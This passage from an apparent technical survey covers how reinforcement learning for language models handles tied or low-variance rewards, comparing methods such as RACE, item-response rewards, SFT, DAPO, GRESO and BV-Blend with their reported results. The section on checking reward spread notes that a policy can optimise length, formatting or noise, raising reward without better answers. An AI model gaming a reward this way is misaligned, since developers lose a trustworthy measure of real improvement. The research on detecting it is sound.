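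2. RACE sets aside a group if its standard deviation is very low (initially 0.03 or less) or if at least 70% of its pairs tie. The remaining groups update the policy.
3. If the answers in a rejected group are nearly the same in wording and meaning, RACE blames the policy and discards the group. Otherwise it blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
4. When a running average shows that about 40% of groups have high scores with little spread, RACE pauses policy training and trains the rubric writer.
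5. The model writes eight new rubrics for each stored pair, and the judge scores both answers under each one. A new rubric earns more when it gives the previously higher-scoring answer a larger lead.
6. Policy training resumes when the rubrics stop improving.

The rubric writer's reward is the new margin divided by the old one, limited to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\text{reward} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

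A new rubric therefore earns the maximum once it matches the old margin, or reaches 0.05 if the old margin was smaller, so there is little incentive to separate the answers further. The old rubric's scores also determine which answer should win, even though RACE stored the pair because that rubric had failed to separate the pair's group of answers well. If the two scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the winner, and the new rubric is rewarded for matching an arbitrary choice. In Chen and colleagues' diagnostics, about 5% of stored pairs had an old margin below 0.025.

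They counted ties and measured the spread during policy training:

| Training step | Groups with all scores tied | Average standard deviation within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.2% | 0.073 |
| 200 | 28.6% | 0.066 |
| 500 | 24.6% | 0.065 |
| 700 | 22.4% | 0.064 |

RACE kept the share of tied groups roughly steady, at 24.5% over all 32,653 groups, but the average spread in scores fell by 12%. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the rubrics were still too easy even after 200 updates to the rubric writer.

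For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same model with EvoLM, which alternates policy and rubric phases of fixed length. EvoLM's share of tied groups stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000. Both runs had completed 500 policy updates by their last checkpoint. However, the EvoLM figures come from 100 fixed prompts and the RACE figures from training groups, so EvoLM's 44% and RACE's 22.4% are only roughly comparable.

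RACE's final policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks for mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. EvoLM averaged 71.3, and a policy trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. A scalar reward model produced the weakest policy, at 63.5, although the reward model was the best at ranking answers on RewardBench2. RACE's gain is sensitive to its settings. Halving the target share of rejected groups, or aiming for phases less than half as long, lowered the average to 71.4, almost the same as EvoLM's. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about open-ended writing, where rubrics matter most.

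Each policy update takes 512 judge calls and each rubric update takes 1,024. With 500 policy updates and 200 rubric updates, rewriting the rubrics adds 80% to the number of judge calls. Each rubric update also requires generating 512 rubrics.

### Getting more information from the same verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues leave the rubric alone and change how its verdicts become a reward. They borrow item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which describes how sharply it separates good outputs from poor ones. An output of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

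$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training proceeds as follows.

1. GPT-5.5 decides whether each output meets each criterion.
2. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion's text and predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$.
3. The algorithm finds the quality $z$ that best explains all of an output's verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around zero. This $z$ is the reward for GRPO.
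4. The network updates its predictions from the new verdicts, because criteria become easier as the policy improves.

Suppose two criteria have $a = 1$ and difficulties of 0 and 2, and the assumed distribution of quality has a variance of 1. One output meets only the easier criterion and another meets only the harder one. Plain points give each output one out of two. The item-response reward is about 0.43 for the first and 0.62 for the second, because meeting a hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality.

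This assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. If the easier criterion is "gives a safe dose" and the harder one is "explains how the drug works", the method ranks an answer that explains the drug but gives an unsafe dose above one that does the reverse. The points the rubric's author assigned to each criterion no longer affect the reward.

The order of tied outputs also depends on the choice of curve. With every $a_j$ fixed at 1, the normal curve separated 83.3% of output pairs with equal counts on the medical dataset and 39.3% on the science dataset. The logistic curve, the other common choice in item response theory, separated none, though it predicted the verdicts almost as well. With either curve, outputs that receive the same verdict on every criterion still tie, so the method can't help once all the outputs meet the whole rubric.

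Across all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, the new reward produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than plain points. The share of total reward variance that lay within prompts was 1.2 to 2.2 times as large. For groups of eight outputs, the figures were:

| Dataset | Tied pairs, plain points | Tied pairs, item response | Within-prompt variance share, plain points | Within-prompt variance share, item response |
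|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5.8% | 3.6% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Science | 20.6% | 19.1% | 17.6% | 24.1% |

The rewards were more spread out for all three starting models, but only Qwen3.5-4B produced a clearly better policy. That policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than one trained on plain points, and gained 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points on the harder medical and science criteria. With Qwen3.5-2B, the policy met 0.2 percentage points fewer criteria, and with Llama-3.1-8B it met 0.1 more. Each condition had only one training run, so these last two differences are too small to count as a loss or a gain.

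The method adds computation equal to about 0.12% of a training step on the medical dataset, and preparing the network takes roughly one to eight GPU hours per dataset. Judging was the slowest part of training, and the estimated difficulties can be used to choose criteria that are likely to be informative for the current outputs. Judging only half the criteria, chosen this way, shortened training steps by 24% to 29%. The resulting policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on plain points with the full rubric.

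## Restoring differences through the starting policy, the prompts and the sampling

A reward model can only distinguish between the answers the policy gives it. If the policy writes eight equally bad answers to a prompt, their scores should be close, and a better reward model or rubric won't change that. Either the policy has to produce answers of different quality, or training has to get its signal from other prompts.

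### Supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning

In 2023, Razin and colleagues compared several remedies on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text. Their policy was T5-base, a small pretrained model that often continued the passage instead of answering the question. On many prompts, all its likely outputs earned about the same low reward. The researchers trained the model with PPO and the Adam optimiser, changed one setting at a time and averaged three runs.

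| Change to the default run | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Learning rate × 100 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate × 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.060 | 0.104 |
| Temperature 2.5 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| Entropy bonus 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
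| Entropy bonus 1 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| SFT first | 0.537 | 0.544 |

None of the new settings gave a higher training reward than the default. A temperature of 1.5 gave a test reward 0.002 higher, but that difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Starting with SFT raised both rewards about fivefold.

Some of that increase came from imitating the reference answers, which reinforcement learning does not use. But SFT also made the reinforcement learning after it more effective. PPO increased the reward by roughly 5 to 18 times as much as it did without SFT, and far fewer prompts had a near-zero reward standard deviation. An SFT phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the inputs led to 96% of the final reward that a full SFT phase gave.

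SFT helped because it could directly change the answers to prompts whose rewards barely varied. Across a sample of 5,000 training prompts, the starting standard deviation of a prompt's reward had a correlation of 0.48 with how much PPO changed the prompt's average reward, but only 0.05 with how much SFT changed it.

The experiment used a small model and no reward learned from human feedback, though SFT works the same way for learned and pass-or-fail rewards. Most RLHF runs already include SFT, but it may not have covered the prompts whose answers now all score alike. You can check by having the reward model score a good human-written answer to each of those prompts. If that answer scores well above all eight of the policy's answers, the policy isn't producing the better text that the reward model can reward, and SFT on a small sample of such answers is worth trying. If it scores about the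 same as poor answers, the reward model needs repair first.

More recent results show that SFT can also do harm. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared training recipes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 48.2 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for GRPO alone. On benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 44.8, compared with 57.3 for GRPO alone. SFT on mathematical reasoning may therefore have reduced the policy's ability in other areas.

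### Why a higher learning rate or temperature doesn't help

A higher learning rate multiplies the contribution of every prompt by the same factor. If a batch contains one prompt with well-spread scores and one with close scores, the first still dominates the update.

For the three-output policy from the section on gradients, the gradient was 33 times smaller with near-equal rewards than with spread-out ones. If a developer compensates by raising the learning rate from 1 to 33, one step on a prompt with near-equal rewards raises the best output's probability from 0.30 to 0.35, about as much as one step on a prompt with spread-out rewards did at the old rate. But at the new rate, one step on a prompt with spread-out rewards raises that probability to more than 0.999. The policy then hardly ever samples the other two outputs, so it has little chance to recover if the reward was wrong.

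A higher rate could help if every prompt were equally flat and the optimiser used plain gradients instead of Adam.

Sampling at a temperature above 1 divides the policy's logits by that temperature before the softmax, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that at each step the policy samples either a sensible token, with a probability of 0.99, or a poor one, with a probability of 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the sensible token's probability falls to 0.91, and the chance of 20 sensible tokens in a row drops from 82% to 15%. The answers vary more, but mostly because more of them contain poor tokens.

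An entropy bonus, which adds reward for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out, has a similar effect. Razin and colleagues argue that both methods can produce a gradient on flat prompts, but that it probably won't point towards better answers because the space of possible texts is so large. With a learned reward, damaged text may also widen the spread of scores and make the run look repaired.

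### Larger groups

Sampling more outputs for each prompt raises the chance of finding a good one. If the reward is pass or fail and each output succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The table uses $p = 0.05$.

| Outputs per prompt | Groups in which all fail | Outputs generated per group with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 24 |
| 16 | 44% | 29 |
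| 32 | 19% | 40 |

Larger groups tie less often, but each useful group takes more samples to produce. In RLOO, they make the update steadier without increasing its expected value, because the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged at any group size. In GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone success's advantage grow with group size, from 2.65 in a group of 8 to 5.57 in a group of 32.

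No practical group size helps if success is rare enough. If one output in a million succeeds, a group of 32 contains a success about 0.003% of the time.

With a learned reward, exact ties are rare at any group size, and sampling more outputs per prompt doesn't change the expected variance of their scores. It only widens the average gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.016, that gap averages about 0.046 with 8 outputs and 0.066 with 32. Sampling four times as many outputs therefore widens the gap by less than 50%, and some of the gap is scoring error.

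Ties can stay common throughout a run. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH problems with eight outputs per prompt. Zero-variance groups, in which all outputs received the same reward, occurred in 58.8% of the run's 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early to 61.8% late in training.

### DAPO: replacing tied groups

DAPO, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced as a variant of GRPO, admits a group to the update only if at least one answer is correct and at least one is wrong. Its dynamic sampling, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes it, keeps the number of prompts in each batch constant:

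1. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt, drawing more prompts than the batch needs.
2. Check every output against the known answer.
3. Discard each group whose outputs are all correct or all wrong.
4. Continue until the batch has its full number of mixed groups.
5. Compute GRPO's advantages and update the policy.

Replacing tied groups helps because the update then averages over a larger number of informative prompts and is less noisy. A tied group adds nothing to the reward gradient, so discarding it without a replacement only changes the size of the average update, and Adam largely cancels that change.

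*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that dynamic sampling takes extra compute because the policy has to generate more outputs. If the outputs tie in 59% of groups, filling a batch takes about 2.4 times as many outputs. If they tie in 80%, it takes five times as many.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much computation the update takes. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained language models to use software tools. Only about 20% of their prompts gave any signal, and the update took three to five times as much computation as generating the outputs. Suppose generation takes one unit of computation and the update takes four. Replacing every tied group then raises the computation per step from five units to nine, but the update uses five times as many informative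 prompts.

Besides adding dynamic sampling to GRPO, DAPO lets the probability of a promising token rise further in one update, penalises overlong answers, weights tokens differently and removes the KL penalty. Comparing full DAPO with GRPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic sampling.

### A threshold for continuous rewards

DAPO's filter needs a definition of "correct". *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) adapted the filter to numerical predictions by accepting any prediction within a fixed tolerance of the true value. If the true value is 30 and the tolerance is 5, predictions of 28 and 31 pass while 36 and 60 fail. The group is mixed, so the filter keeps it, but 36 gets no more reward than 60. With a tolerance of 50, all four predictions pass and get the same reward.

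A learned reward has no true value to compare with. A fixed pass mark wouldn't work either, because each prompt shifts the scores by an arbitrary amount. The filter has to use the spread of scores within each group, for example by keeping only groups whose standard deviation exceeds a threshold. The threshold should depend on the reward model's scoring error, which a developer can estimate from labelled pairs of the policy's outputs.

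Suppose the scoring error is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is 0.03. Then only about 3% of groups of eight equally good outputs pass the filter. But if the outputs' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, the filter still rejects about two thirds of the groups, and groups with large errors are overrepresented among those it keeps. A lower threshold keeps more real differences but also more noise. Systematic errors, such as scoring longer answers higher, can pass any threshold.

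Dropping a group with exactly tied scores loses no reward gradient, but if the scores are only close, dropping the group can lose a small, correct preference. Filtering can also remove whole kinds of prompt from training. If the reward model can't separate short creative answers, the filter will discard most prompts that ask for them, and the mean reward over the remaining prompts may rise while the policy's creative writing stays the same or gets worse. Logging which kinds of prompt the filter drops and reading some of their outputs can help catch this.

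DAPO has no KL penalty, so discarding a group doesn't remove one. In an RLHF run with a KL penalty, dropping flat prompts also removes the penalty that keeps their answers near the reference model, while training on other prompts continues to change the shared parameters. A developer can avoid this by keeping the flat prompts in the batch for the KL term only.

### GRESO: predicting which prompts to skip

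DAPO can detect a tie only after generating the outputs. According to Yu and colleagues, GRESO avoids some of that computation by using a prompt's past rewards to predict whether it will be uninformative and, if so, skipping it before generation.

Liu and colleagues used a related rule for tool-calling:

1. Record whether all of a prompt's outputs were correct in each epoch.
2. Count how many epochs in a row this has happened.
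3. Skip the prompt if the count has reached $k$.
4. Generate outputs only for the remaining prompts.

The prediction was already fairly accurate with $k=1$. For most of training, a prompt whose outputs were all correct in one epoch had more than an 80% chance of the same result in the next epoch on single-turn tasks, and more than a 90% chance on multi-turn tasks. Skipping prompts after one or two such epochs sped up training without lowering final performance.

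The rule applies only to prompts that the policy has solved. Removing prompts with only wrong outputs requires more caution. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight contain only failures, so removing a prompt after one such group would discard most prompts of this difficulty. Three groups in a row would still all fail 29% of the time. A skipped prompt also produces no new rewards, so the training code has to retry it occasionally to detect whether its success rate has changed.

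For a learned reward, the code can store the standard deviation of rewards within each of a prompt's recent groups, instead of the prompt's count of correct groups. It should average over several groups before skipping a prompt, since a single group of eight gives only a rough estimate. It should clear the history whenever the reward model changes, because the new model may give different scores to outputs that the old one scored alike.

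Liu and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for each update by using only some of the outputs in each group, chosen to maximize reward variance. With pass-or-fail rewards, this means balancing successes and failures. If the reward is learned, the method keeps the highest and lowest scores, which also selects the outputs with the largest scoring errors. The variance of the selected outputs doesn't show whether the policy's outputs have become easier to separate.

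### RL-ZVP and other ways to use a tied group

RL-ZVP keeps tied groups and uses token entropy to give them nonzero advantages. The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ ranges over the possible next tokens. Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when several are plausible. The method runs in three steps:

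1. Find the groups whose outputs all received the same reward.
2. Calculate the entropy at each position in those outputs.
3. Turn the entropies into advantages for individual tokens and update the policy with them.

There is some evidence that high-entropy tokens matter more to accuracy than low-entropy ones. Yu and colleagues took 2,460 problems that a trained policy had solved and replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution with random ones. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy tokens.

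Entropy shows where the policy was uncertain but not whether its choice was good. That information has to come from the shared reward, which is crude. In the same paper, a language model judged 51.5% of the reasoning steps in wrong solutions to be correct, so an update that lowers the probability of the uncertain tokens in an all-wrong group will also make some good steps less likely. The method needs no extra outputs, so it takes less compute than resampling.

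*BV-Blend* gets its signal from past rewards on similar prompts. It groups the training prompts by meaning and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. It then blends these with the current group's mean and variance:

$$b = w\,\mu_{\text{hist}} + (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{group}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - b}{\sqrt{w\,\sigma^2_{\text{hist}} + (1-w)\,\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}}$$

The weight $w$ is larger when the cluster's history is more reliable. Suppose the cluster has a mean reward of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24, and $w$ is 0.5. Each of the eight answers then gets an advantage of +0.87 if all are correct, or −0.58 if all are wrong.

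These advantages help only if the policy's outputs can receive different rewards. If every likely answer is wrong, they all get the same constant advantage, which only moves the policy at random. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chang and colleagues report an average of 51.7 on mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5 for their GRPO run, and 64.1 against 57.3 on other subjects. These averages don't show how much of the gain came from tied groups, because the method changes the advantages in every group.

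Both methods need a reward with a fixed meaning, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A learned reward has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so its sign doesn't indicate whether an answer is good. With a baseline shared between prompts, training could reward every answer to one prompt and punish every answer to another. If the score of a fixed reference answer to each prompt is subtracted, the sign shows whether an answer scored above or below the reference. A threshold is then needed to determine which groups count as tied.

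Another option is to add a second reward that varies when the first doesn't. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) rewarded both correctness and variety in the wording and structure of the reasoning. When they added the diversity reward to GRPO after the same SFT phase, average accuracy on the six main test sets rose from 74.9% to 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 72.8% to 72.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

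When all the answers in a group get the same correctness reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the second reward's weight, so a diversity term worth 1% of the total has the same effect as one worth 50%. If all the answers are wrong, the policy learns to write more varied wrong answers. The same happens when a learned reward model gives the answers close scores. Without the division, the diversity term's effect stays proportional to its weight.

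### When every answer is already correct

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared many of these changes on the same problems. They kept about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, and trained two Qwen3 models on them with GRPO. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

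| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a larger model's solutions, then GRPO | 27.6 | 37.6 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Irrelevant text added to problems | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Judge's score for reasoning added | 30.0 | 38.2 |
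| Judge's score for diversity added | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Three artificial zero rewards added per group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Plain GRPO still improved both models a little. Eight correct answers don't prove that a problem is fully solved, since a model with a 90% success rate has a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Some groups would therefore have been mixed during training.

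Adding a reward model's score and adding deliberately wrong solutions were the only two changes that beat plain GRPO at both model sizes. Each of the others helped at most one model.

Adding the reward model's score is the closest of these changes to ordinary RLHF. Yang and colleagues added half of the score to the correctness reward. When every answer in a group is correct, the score alone determines which answers the policy learns from, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor of one half. The gain was 1.5 points for the larger model and 0.7 for the smaller one. Three plain GRPO runs of the smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so its gain could be partly luck.

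The most effective change works as follows:

1. Find a problem on which all eight answers are correct.
2. Ask the current policy to solve it again as a student with one subtle misconception, ending in a wrong answer.
3. Form a group of eight with two of these wrong solutions and six correct ones.
4. Apply GRPO, which gives each correct solution an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

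Over three runs of the smaller model, this averaged 32.0, compared with 29.4 for GRPO. It also raised the average from 38.0 to 39.8 when only 40% of the training problems were saturated.

The content of the wrong solutions mattered. When Yang and colleagues kept a correct solution and replaced only its final answer, the averages fell to 27.7 and 33.4, below plain GRPO. The rewards differed just as much, but the update penalized correct reasoning. A related weakness of adding artificial zeros to the rewards is that all the correct answers get the same positive advantage, so the update can't favour one over another.

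With a learned reward, a developer could ask the policy for a deliberately worse answer and let the reward model score it. This works only if the reward model scores the worse answer clearly lower. The method also teaches the policy to avoid a mistake it may rarely make, and the good answers remain as hard to tell apart as before. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results carry over to open-ended tasks.

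### When every answer is wrong

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the opposite case. They gave the model a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked it for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches, each ten nodes long. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path during training, so every reward was zero.

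They tried four algorithms, and all of them failed:

- Dr. GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of sampled continuations. Every continuation failed, so every step scored zero.
- Progress rewards use a second policy to complete the answers. Two stronger policies, with 65% and 85% accuracy on the task, produced nonzero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, but the trained model often degenerated into repeated text.
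- Best-of-N finetuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. It was either unstable or learned nothing.

Changing the prompts so that half the training problems had five branches of five nodes let plain Dr. GRPO learn the hard version too. Easier problems didn't always help. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and when their branches had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Training on a mixture of all the difficulties also worked, so a developer doesn't have to know the right level beforehand. The evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out SFT.

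A hard problem can also be broken into easier steps. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits each problem into sub-questions with answers that a program can check. If fewer than half of the policy's answers to the original problem are correct, the policy answers the sub-questions first and then the original problem. It earns credit for each sub-answer only if all the earlier ones are correct too. With three sub-questions, getting only the first right earns 0.17, getting all three right earns 0.5, and solving the original problem as well earns 1.

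Unlike VinePPO's step scores, this partial credit is available even when no attempt reaches the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.9% accuracy on four benchmarks after this stage, compared with 55.8% for GRPO on problems from the same source. The method has to generate a second group of outputs for every problem it splits, and someone has to prepare the sub-questions and their answers in advance.

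With a learned reward, answers to a hard prompt get low scores that are close together, instead of all zeros. The developer can identify such prompts by comparing these scores with the score of a good reference answer. The developer can then add easier prompts that need the same skill, such as summarising one page before a long report, and choose those on which the policy's answers already differ clearly in quality and score. Partial credit needs more care, because a reward model trained on complete answers may score fragments unreliably.

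## Checking that a wider spread of rewards is an improvement

Any fix that widens the gaps between a reward model's scores gives the policy a training signal. If the wider gaps come from length, formatting or noise, the policy optimizes for those. Reward can then rise just as it would after a good fix, so neither the reward curve nor the reward variance shows whether the answers are getting better.

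### Four public reward models and six policies

In 2025, Razin and colleagues trained policies with four publicly available reward models. The four public models scored 65.4 (RM-Gemma-2B), 74.5 (RM-Tulu-V2-8B), 88.4 (GRM-Gemma-2-2B) and 90.9 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) on RewardBench. The starting policies were six small Pythia and Llama-3.2 models. They finetuned four of these on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with ranked answers, and used Meta's instruction-tuned versions for the other two. They trained each policy three times with each reward model, using RLOO for one pass through about 8,300 prompts per run. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the ground-truth reward.

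The starting policy generated ten outputs for each of 500 prompts. To make variances comparable across reward models, they subtracted the mean of each model's 5,000 scores and divided by the standard deviation. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences among outputs for the same prompt. Each table cell gives the reward variance, then the on-policy accuracy, which is the share of pairs of the policy's own outputs that the reward model ranks in the same order as ArmoRM.

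| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | RM-Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.405 / 70.0% | 0.528 / 70.0% | 0.544 / 70.5% | 0.549 / 63.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.419 / 72.0% | 0.518 / 73.5% | 0.527 / 74.1% | 0.540 / 64.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.500 / 71.6% | 0.562 / 73.7% | 0.600 / 73.7% | 0.644 / 67.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.397 / 73.6% | 0.453 / 76.3% | 0.472 / 75.6% | 0.552 / 67.4% |
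| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.261 / 73.1% | 0.323 / 75.8% | 0.299 / 75.1% | 0.336 / 64.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.249 / 71.4% | 0.301 / 74.3% | 0.279 / 73.0% | 0.320 / 65.1% |

RM-Gemma-2B has the highest variance and the lowest accuracy in every row. The next table shows how much training on each reward model raised that model's own score and the ground-truth reward, in that order.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | RM-Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
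|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.322 / 0.176 | 0.272 / 0.148 | 0.457 / 0.173 | 0.474 / 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.331 / 0.140 | 0.288 / 0.167 | 0.384 / 0.131 | 0.583 / 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.487 / 0.280 | 0.484 / 0.278 | 0.743 / 0.320 | 0.898 / 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.415 / 0.248 | 0.418 / 0.272 | 0.554 / 0.248 | 0.870 / 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.194 / 0.105 | 0.232 / 0.124 | 0.213 / 0.097 | 0.339 / 0.101 |
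| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.184 / 0.096 | 0.223 / 0.099 | 0.227 / 0.091 | 0.255 / 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B also produced the largest rise in its own score every time, but never the largest rise in ground-truth reward. With Pythia-2.8B, its own score rose twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's, while the ground-truth reward rose little more than half as much. It produced the smallest ground-truth rise for four of the six policies, though for the two Llama SFT policies the shortfall is within the variation between runs. The ground-truth reward still rose in every case, so over a run this short, poor accuracy made much of the policy's change useless but did not make the policy worse.

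RM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Gemma-2-2B are almost equally accurate on UltraFeedback's own answers, at 80.0% and 80.2%. The difference between them appears only on the policy's outputs, so testing on UltraFeedback's answers would not have revealed it.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best reward model for the Llama-3.2-1B SFT policy, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was clearly the best for the instruction-tuned model of the same size. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B performed best, with about equal results. The three larger policies all did best with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, so the evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy comes mainly from the 1-billion-parameter models.

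Razin and colleagues also proved that the dependence can be as strong as you like. Take two outputs to one prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$, both with a high ground-truth reward. Reward model A gives 1 to $y_A$ and −1 to everything else. Reward model B gives 1 to $y_B$ and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes the rewarded output with probability $p$, the reward variance is

$$4p(1-p)$$

A policy that writes $y_A$ one time in ten and $y_B$ one time in a million has a variance of 0.36 under model A and 0.000004 under model B. For a tabular policy, the time model A needs to produce a given gain in ground-truth reward has a fixed upper limit. If the policy writes $y_B$ with probability at most $1/T^2$, then under model B the time to gain $g$ is at least

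$$t_g \ge \frac{n}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big(1-e^{-g/2}\big)\,T$$

where $n$ is the number of training prompts. Making $y_B$ rarer increases $T$, and with it the wait, without limit. A second policy with the two probabilities swapped learns quickly from model B and slowly from model A. The proof gives both policies the same average ground-truth reward at the start, so neither has a head start.

The public reward models' order by variance changes much less from policy to policy. The only change is that RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranks above GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on the SFT policies and below it on the instruction-tuned ones. The variances themselves change more, ranging from 0.25 to 0.34 for the instruction-tuned policies and from 0.40 to 0.64 for the others. Variance doesn't explain the Pythia-1B result. GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave that policy the lowest variance of the four reward models but the highest average gain, with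 the same on-policy accuracy as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Which outputs it scored highly must have mattered in some way that neither variance nor accuracy captures.

A developer should measure a repaired reward model on outputs from the policy it will train, because a good result on an earlier policy's outputs may not carry over.

### The case for limiting the spread

Razin and colleagues leave open how best to train a reward model for higher variance. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards didn't change the overall trends in their results. They suggest that encouraging larger margins during reward-model training might help.

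Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, give a reason to be cautious about a wider spread of rewards. They study over-optimisation of the reward model, in which it becomes more accurate on data like its training data while its accuracy on new prompts, or on answers from new language models, stalls or falls. In their runs, the length of the scalar head's weight vector stayed close to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss widened the margins by moving the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers apart, some pairs much further than others. Hong and colleagues argue that the resulting scatter in the lengths of hidden states is the main source of over-optimisation.

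Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss. For a batch of $n$ pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + c\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i^+ + r_i^-\big)\right)^{2}$$

Hong and colleagues say that their penalty restrains extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each output's score. That is the gradient of a penalty on the square of each score, which does pull in extreme scores but also shrinks margins. Their formula, however, penalises only the batch average, so scores of 10, 1, −1 and −10 incur no penalty. When there is a penalty, it pushes every score in the same direction by the same amount. Anyone copying the method would need to check which version the released code uses.

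They tested it on Llama and Qwen reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training set had 51,200 examples from UltraFeedback, with answers from 17 language models, and ArmoRM again supplied the ground truth. Four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with answers from the original 17 models or from four others. The penalised reward models agreed best with ArmoRM on all four sets. A loss designed to push scores further apart did worse than the plain Bradley–Terry loss:

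$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} - \ln\sigma(r^+) - \ln\sigma(-r^-)$$

This bears directly on the suggestion to train for larger margins, since the extra terms reward exactly that and accuracy fell.

The policy also benefited. The ArmoRM score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with RLOO kept rising with the penalised reward model, but stalled in the second half of training with the plain one.

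Hong and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a stronger preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

| Penalty weight $c$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
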